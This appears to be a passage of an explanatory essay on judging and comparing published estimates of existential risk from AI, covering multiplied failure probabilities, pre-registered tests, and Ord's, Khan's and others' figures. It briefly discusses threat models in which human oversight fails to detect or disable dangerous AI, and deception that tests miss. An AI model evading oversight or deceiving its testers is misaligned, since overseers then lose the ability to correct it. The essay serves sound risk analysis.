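| People detect and disable dangerous AI | Safety methods rely on fallible people and machines | Dangerous behaviour often appears in use after tests have missed it |

Humanity needs only one of these stories to come true. To calculate the risk, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that they fail, each time assuming that the earlier ones have failed:

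P(destruction) = P(1 fails) × P(2 fails | 1 fails) × P(3 fails | 1 and 2 fail) × P(4 fails | 1, 2 and 3 fail)

The risk is about 66% if each story has a 10% chance of success, 6.25% if each has a 50% chance, and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. Someone who gives each story a chance between 5% and 25% should put the risk between about 32% and 81%. The paper mistakenly gives the lower figure as 24%.

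The formula shows how confident a sceptic must be to conclude that the risk is low. Suppose she is 80% sure that scientific barriers or a ban will stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. For her estimate of the total risk to be below 5%, she must also be more than 75% sure that, if AI does become that powerful, its goals or human oversight will save humanity, because 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. Cappelen and colleagues think the difficulties with each story make the most optimistic figures unreasonable.

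However, their estimates are not comparable with forecasts for 2100, because they cover a few thousand years and their idea of destruction includes a drastic, lasting fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. The long period matters most for oversight, since a constant risk of 0.01% a year adds up to about 26% over 3,000 years but only about 0.7% by 2100. A sceptic could therefore accept much of their argument and still give a very low forecast for this century.

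Their formula also doesn't provide the evidence for any of the four probabilities. A sceptic who says "oversight will work" has made as little contact with observation as somebody who says "AI will kill everyone". Both can use the same procedure:

1. **Name the rival.** For example, the rival to "safety methods will keep working as AI improves" might be "methods that work on weak AI will fail on stronger AI".
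2. **Choose an observation on which the two theories differ.** Researchers could take the best method for preventing a certain kind of deception in one generation of AI and test it, unchanged, on the next.
3. **Write down what each theory implies before running the test.** Suppose both sides agree that the method has an 80% chance of working on the next generation if the sceptic is right and a 30% chance if the worried person is right.
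4. **Record what would make each person give up.** Both might agree to abandon a theory once its probability falls below 50%.

With these figures, a success favours the sceptic by 80 to 30, or about 2.7 to 1, and a failure favours the worried person by 70 to 20, or 3.5 to 1. If the tests are independent, a worried person who starts out 90% confident in her theory should fall to about 77% after one success, 56% after two and 32% after three. So it would take three successes in a row to bring her below 50%. If she had started at 99%, it would take five.

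A sceptic who starts at 90% should drop to 72% after one failure and 42% after two. If either of them rejects these numbers, they can change the probabilities or choose another test, as long as they do it before the results arrive.

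## Judging a published claim and what may rest on it

Most published claims about existential risk come without a test that their authors agreed to in advance. Readers meet them in a headline, a quotation or one line of a list, often without a date or a definition. Before asking whether such a claim is true, a reader can try to answer seven questions:

1. What were the author's exact words, and when did the author use them?
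2. What would have to happen for the claim to be true?
3. By when would it have to happen?
4. What does the author assume people will do about the danger?
5. Is the probability one person's estimate, a group's median or mean, or only a limit such as "more than 10%"?
6. Does it rest on counts of past events, on a model or on somebody's judgement?
7. What evidence would make the author raise or lower it?

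### Six claims in print

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by many scientists and executives, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The heading of its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) made a different claim, that the risk of extinction from AI is "on Scale with Nuclear War". Somebody who thinks AI is much less likely than nuclear war to kill everyone could still give it equal priority, perhaps because fewer people are working on it. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the statement's preamble, in which the organisers, who weren't offering a forecast, hoped to "open up discussion" of severe risks that people find hard to raise.

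The table compares that sentence with five other claims. Ord's one in six is in a database of estimates that Aird (2020) compiled from books, papers and interviews. So is the astronomer Martin Rees's view that our present civilisation had "no better than fifty-fifty" odds of surviving this century. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the 15% that Lina Khan gave, while she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, as her p(doom), her probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. The two newest claims are Hubinger's warning and an analysis by Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*

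| Claim | What is missing | Nearest forecastable version |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023: reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" | A number and a window; no observation could refute a "should" | AI is at least as likely as nuclear war to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by the end of 2100 |
| Ord, 2020: a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe by 2120 | A threshold for lost potential, and a judge | A one-in-six chance that, by the end of 2120, fewer than 5,000 people are alive or world population has stayed below a tenth of its 2020 level for fifty years |
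| Rees, 2003: even odds, at best, for "our present civilization" this century | What counts as the end of a civilisation | A 50% chance that world production falls by 90% within ten years, before the end of 2100 |
| Khan: a p(doom) of 15% | The outcome, the window and the assumptions about policy | A 15% chance that fewer than 5,000 people are alive at the end of 2100 because of AI |
| Hubinger, September 2026: more than a 10% chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" | A single figure, since "more than 10%" includes 90%, and a judge | A 15% chance that fewer than 5,000 people are alive at the end of September 2036 because of AI |
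| Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026: AI "could contribute to" extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment | A number, a window and the size of the contribution | A 1% chance that every human is dead by the end of 2100 and would not have been without AI |

The figures in the last two rows are only examples, because Hubinger gave a lower limit and Sienicki and Sienicki deliberately give no probability. The word "could" is consistent with any probability above zero.

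Rewriting a claim can also change how likely it is. Ord's one-in-six estimate includes dystopias that the version in the table leaves out, so he should give that version a lower probability.

You can infer very little about a person's estimate of the risk from their signature on the 2023 statement. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause extinction by 2100. That was about five times their estimate for nuclear weapons, so they would have accepted the forecastable version of the statement. Someone who puts the risk at 50% could sign the same statement.

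### Different figures, same beliefs

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list the p(doom) of twelve public figures, from 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They warn that many of these people give no time frame and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or another existential catastrophe, but the list itself contains only names and percentages.

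Grey and Segerie also write that AI researchers in a 2023 survey put the risk of extinction within 100 years at 14.4% on average. That figure apparently comes from the AI Impacts question that also covered permanent and severe disempowerment, so part of the 14.4% may reflect futures in which people survive.

The list gives 46% for Christiano, while Aird records a figure of about 10% from him in 2019. The 10% was his estimate of how much the risk of failing to align AI, in a narrow sense of "align", reduces the expected value of the future. Unless we know what outcome the 46% refers to, we can't tell whether he changed his mind. He also said in 2019 that he had made the 10% up, and that anyone who asked him again would get different numbers.

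One person can give several estimates of a risk without contradiction if each depends on different conditions. As Aird interprets his remarks, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave a 5% chance that AI acting against humans would cause an existential catastrophe. He gave 10% if people concerned with the long-term future did nothing more to prevent it, and 70% if AI's abilities made a sudden jump.

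Suppose three colleagues, Ruth, Tom and Ines, agree on all of the following:

- There is an even chance that governments will tighten their policies on AI.
- The chance that humans lose control of AI by 2100 is 6% if policies tighten and 14% if they don't, which makes 10% overall.
- If humans lose control by 2100, there is a 20% chance of extinction by then. AI won't cause extinction in any other way.
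- The chance that humans lose control at any time, including after 2100, is 25%.

A journalist asks each of them for a p(doom).

| | What "doom" means to them | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Extinction by 2100 | 2% |
| Tom | Any loss of human control, at any time | 25% |
| Ines | Loss of control by 2100, if present policy continues | 14% |

The journalist could print all three answers accurately and still leave readers thinking that Tom is twelve times as worried as Ruth. Equal answers can also mislead, because two people who both say 10% disagree greatly if one means extinction by 2030 and the other means any loss of control in the next thousand years.

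### An average of unlike things

Aird tried to make estimates of the total risk easier to compare by converting eight of them into probabilities per century, assuming a constant hazard rate.

| Who and when | Outcome | Window | Estimate | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Leslie, 1996 | Extinction | Five centuries | At least 30% | 7% |
| Martin Rees, 2003 | End of present civilisation | To the end of the century | 50% | 51% |
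| Participants at a conference, 2008 | Extinction | Before 2100 | 19% | 20% |
| Willard Wells, 2009 | Extinction | One year | 0.3–0.4% | 30% |
| Fergus Simpson, 2016 | Global catastrophe | One year | 0.2% | 18% |
| Metaculus forecasters, 2019 | No living humans | By 2100 | 1% | 1.3% |
| William MacAskill, 2019 or 2020 | Existential catastrophe | The 21st century | 1% | 1.3% |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | By 2120 | 17% | 17% |

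The mean of about 18% per century is weaker support for Ord's figure than it seems. It combines estimates of two different outcomes, the end of present civilisation and the death of every human, and removing Rees's estimate alone lowers it to 13.5%.

Aird warns that most of the estimates in each category are not of exactly the same thing. He adds that many of the people had probably seen one another's figures, so the eight opinions aren't independent. He also sometimes had to guess what an author meant. For example, one wrote about nuclear war in the next 200 years for an organisation that usually considers 100, and Aird couldn't tell whether the 200 was a mistake. The database is therefore useful for finding the original claims, but an average of its estimates would be unreliable.

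### What a government must be able to explain

Even a well-defined estimate may be a poor reason for a law. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a horse-race tipster doesn't have to explain the odds, because anyone can ignore them, but a government has to justify its restrictions to the people it restricts. They write that in a liberal democracy, the state shouldn't limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

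Their example is a ban on releasing open AI models, which anyone can download and change. The ban would mainly burden the people and companies that benefit from these models, and a minister would have to persuade them to give up that benefit because of a speculative danger. If they asked where the probability of that danger came from, the minister could cite only somebody's judgement, not a reference class or a theory.

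Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a number makes a guess look better supported than it is, because people are used to probabilities that come from data. Khan described her view as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a techno-optimist's figure to be about a thousand times lower, or 0.015%. In their view, experts turn vague fears into precise numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They disagree with the Center for AI Safety's statement but prefer its bluntness to this process. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, note that people in national security often use the worry about precision to justify vague language, but that researchers had rarely tested it rigorously.

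A guessed probability could do the most damage in a cost-benefit calculation. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, enough to justify extreme measures such as stopping AI development. A 0.01% chance amounts to 800,000. If the probability could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, the expected deaths used to justify the policy could easily be wrong by the same factor.

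Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why estimates of existential risk from AI may be too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting, and giving a high p(doom) can show commitment to a cause. They leave out reasons why the estimates may be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. That may be a fair rule for debating a law, but it doesn't establish whether the estimates are too high.

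They don't object to companies using such forecasts for their own decisions. They want forecasters to publish their methods and evidence, and governments to choose policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

### What happens without a number

A government that refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose the world's governments are considering a rule that would cost $10 billion and cut the chance of extinction by a tenth. They normally spend up to $5 million to save a life. If p is the chance of extinction without the rule, the rule is worth its cost when

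p × 0.1 × 8 billion × $5 million > $10 billion

which means that p has to be above 1 in 400,000. If the governments reject the rule as too expensive, they are acting as if the risk were lower than that, although nobody has stated or defended the figure. They might instead reject it because they think it would fail or even make things worse, but they should have to defend that judgement too.

The same calculation gives Narayanan and Kapoor good reason to worry, because almost any guess about the risk from AI is higher than 1 in 400,000, so the rule would pass whichever guess the governments used. The governments would learn more by checking whether the rule would cut the risk by a tenth.

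Defenders of forecasting also argue that giving numerical probabilities makes people accountable. In January 2022 President Biden called a Russian invasion of Ukraine a "distinct possibility", a phrase he could have defended whether or not Russia invaded. We can score the forecasts on Metaculus, which put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February.

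A score can also expose mistakes that people could otherwise explain away. Grey and Segerie describe a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters predicted that AI's best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, would be 12.7% by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 assessments by national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners and found that the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident. Two minutes of training improved their performance significantly.

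This reply is strong for events that people can check but much weaker for extinction. If someone publishes a 10% chance of extinction by 2100, readers can hold her accountable for how she worded the forecast and for any later changes to it, but not for the result. Her record on earlier events helps only if skill at forecasting those events carries over to forecasting extinction.

Uncertainty doesn't by itself favour inaction. A reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* agreed that policies should be helpful even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they should also be helpful if it is high. A policy chosen only on the assumption that the risk is negligible could be far too weak if the risk is high.

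The argument about legitimacy can also be used against a company that builds a dangerous system. The company imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and they could reasonably reject its belief that the system is safe. Grey and Segerie point out that drug companies have to test a medicine extensively before they may sell it. A trial can show that a medicine is reasonably safe, but nobody knows what test would show that an AI system couldn't help to cause extinction. A rule that demanded such proof might amount to a ban.

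The greater the burden a policy imposes, the more justification it should need. Narayanan and Kapoor have a good case against a restrictive ban that rests only on somebody's p(doom), but their case is much weaker against a light requirement, such as reporting serious accidents, which would be useful at almost any level of risk.

### Probability and confidence

Two equal estimates can deserve different treatment. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) distinguish the probability of an event from confidence, which is how sound a basis the analyst has for that probability. An analyst who gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning may have studied the race thoroughly and found it even, or may know nothing about it. Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into three parts.

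Evidence is **reliable** to the extent that the resulting estimate doesn't depend on what the analyst believed at the start. Suppose one person starts at 1% and another at 50%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 moves them to 2% and 67%, so their estimates still depend mostly on their starting beliefs. Evidence with a ratio of 10,000 moves both to at least 99%.

**The range of reasonable opinion** is how far apart the estimates of sensible, informed people could be.

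**Responsiveness** is how much the estimate might change if people gathered more information.

Friedman and Zeckhauser explain that the reliability of the evidence makes no direct difference in standard decision theory, where a 10% chance counts as 10% whatever its source. But they think reliability matters ethically when a government wants to harm or restrict people, just as a court needs evidence to convict a defendant even if he is probably guilty.

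Narayanan and Kapoor give an example from 2007, when CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President George W. Bush about a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria. Hayden was sure it was part of a weapons program. But his analysts couldn't find the other parts, such as a plant for reprocessing fuel, so he could report that conclusion only with low confidence. Bush decided not to attack, because his policy required an imminent threat. The case supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a high probability alone may not justify coercion.

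In Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiments, each of the three parts of confidence separately affected how national security professionals judged a decision, and even beginners could tell the parts apart. Readers should therefore be able to follow a claim that reports all three.

Ord's estimate for asteroids and the tournament superforecasters' shortest-range estimate for AI make a useful comparison, because both are one in a million.

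| | Asteroid or comet | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | Extinction by 2030 |
| Evidence | Counts of impacts, and physics | Forecasters' judgement |
| Range of opinion | Another estimate in Aird's database is 1.3 in a million | One superforecaster first gave 21.9% |
| Response to new information | A full survey of the sky could bring it close to zero or find an object on its way | A serious incident could raise it, but forecasters disagree about how much |

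The wide range of AI risk estimates matters even to someone who cares only about the probability, because a 1% chance that the most worried superforecaster is right is enough to put the risk above 0.2%. The two asteroid estimates are so close that choosing between them makes almost no difference.

Responsiveness matters most when a government could wait. Suppose two dangers each have a 1% chance of causing $300 billion of damage, and $2 billion would prevent either. Acting now prevents $3 billion of expected damage for $2 billion, so it is worth $1 billion on average in both cases. For one danger, a year of study has a 10% chance of showing that the true risk is 10%, and otherwise shows that there is no risk. Waiting and acting only if the risk is real is worth $2.8 billion on average, provided that the disaster doesn't happen during the study. For the other danger, no study would change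 the 1%, so the government gains nothing by waiting.

The cruxes that forecasters found for AI in 2023 were closer to the second case. For the median worried participant, the best crux provided only about 5% of the information that certainty would. Unless several cruxes together provide far more, a government that postpones a decision about AI until 2030 may not know much more by then.

### Reporting a claim

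Someone who repeats an estimate can keep most of this information in a few lines. For Ord's one in six, they might be:

- **Wording and date.** In 2020 Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at about one in six. The term includes collapse without recovery and inescapable dystopia as well as extinction.
- **Range.** He wrote that his figures were meant to show "the right order of magnitude", so 5% and 50% are both roughly compatible with this one.
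- **Basis.** It is a judgement. More than half comes from AI, which he puts at 10%: a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future.
- **What would change it.** Ord supported the 20% partly by pointing out that researchers trying to align AI find the work extremely difficult and aren't very hopeful. A method that they trusted should lower it.

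The last item can also be quantified. If such a method cut the 20% to 5%, Ord's figure for AI would fall from 10% to 2.5%. If his other estimates stayed the same and the dangers were independent, the total risk would fall from about one in six to one in nine.

A newspaper with room for one sentence could print: "In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord guessed that humanity had roughly a one-in-six chance of extinction or another unrecoverable disaster by 2120, mostly because of AI."
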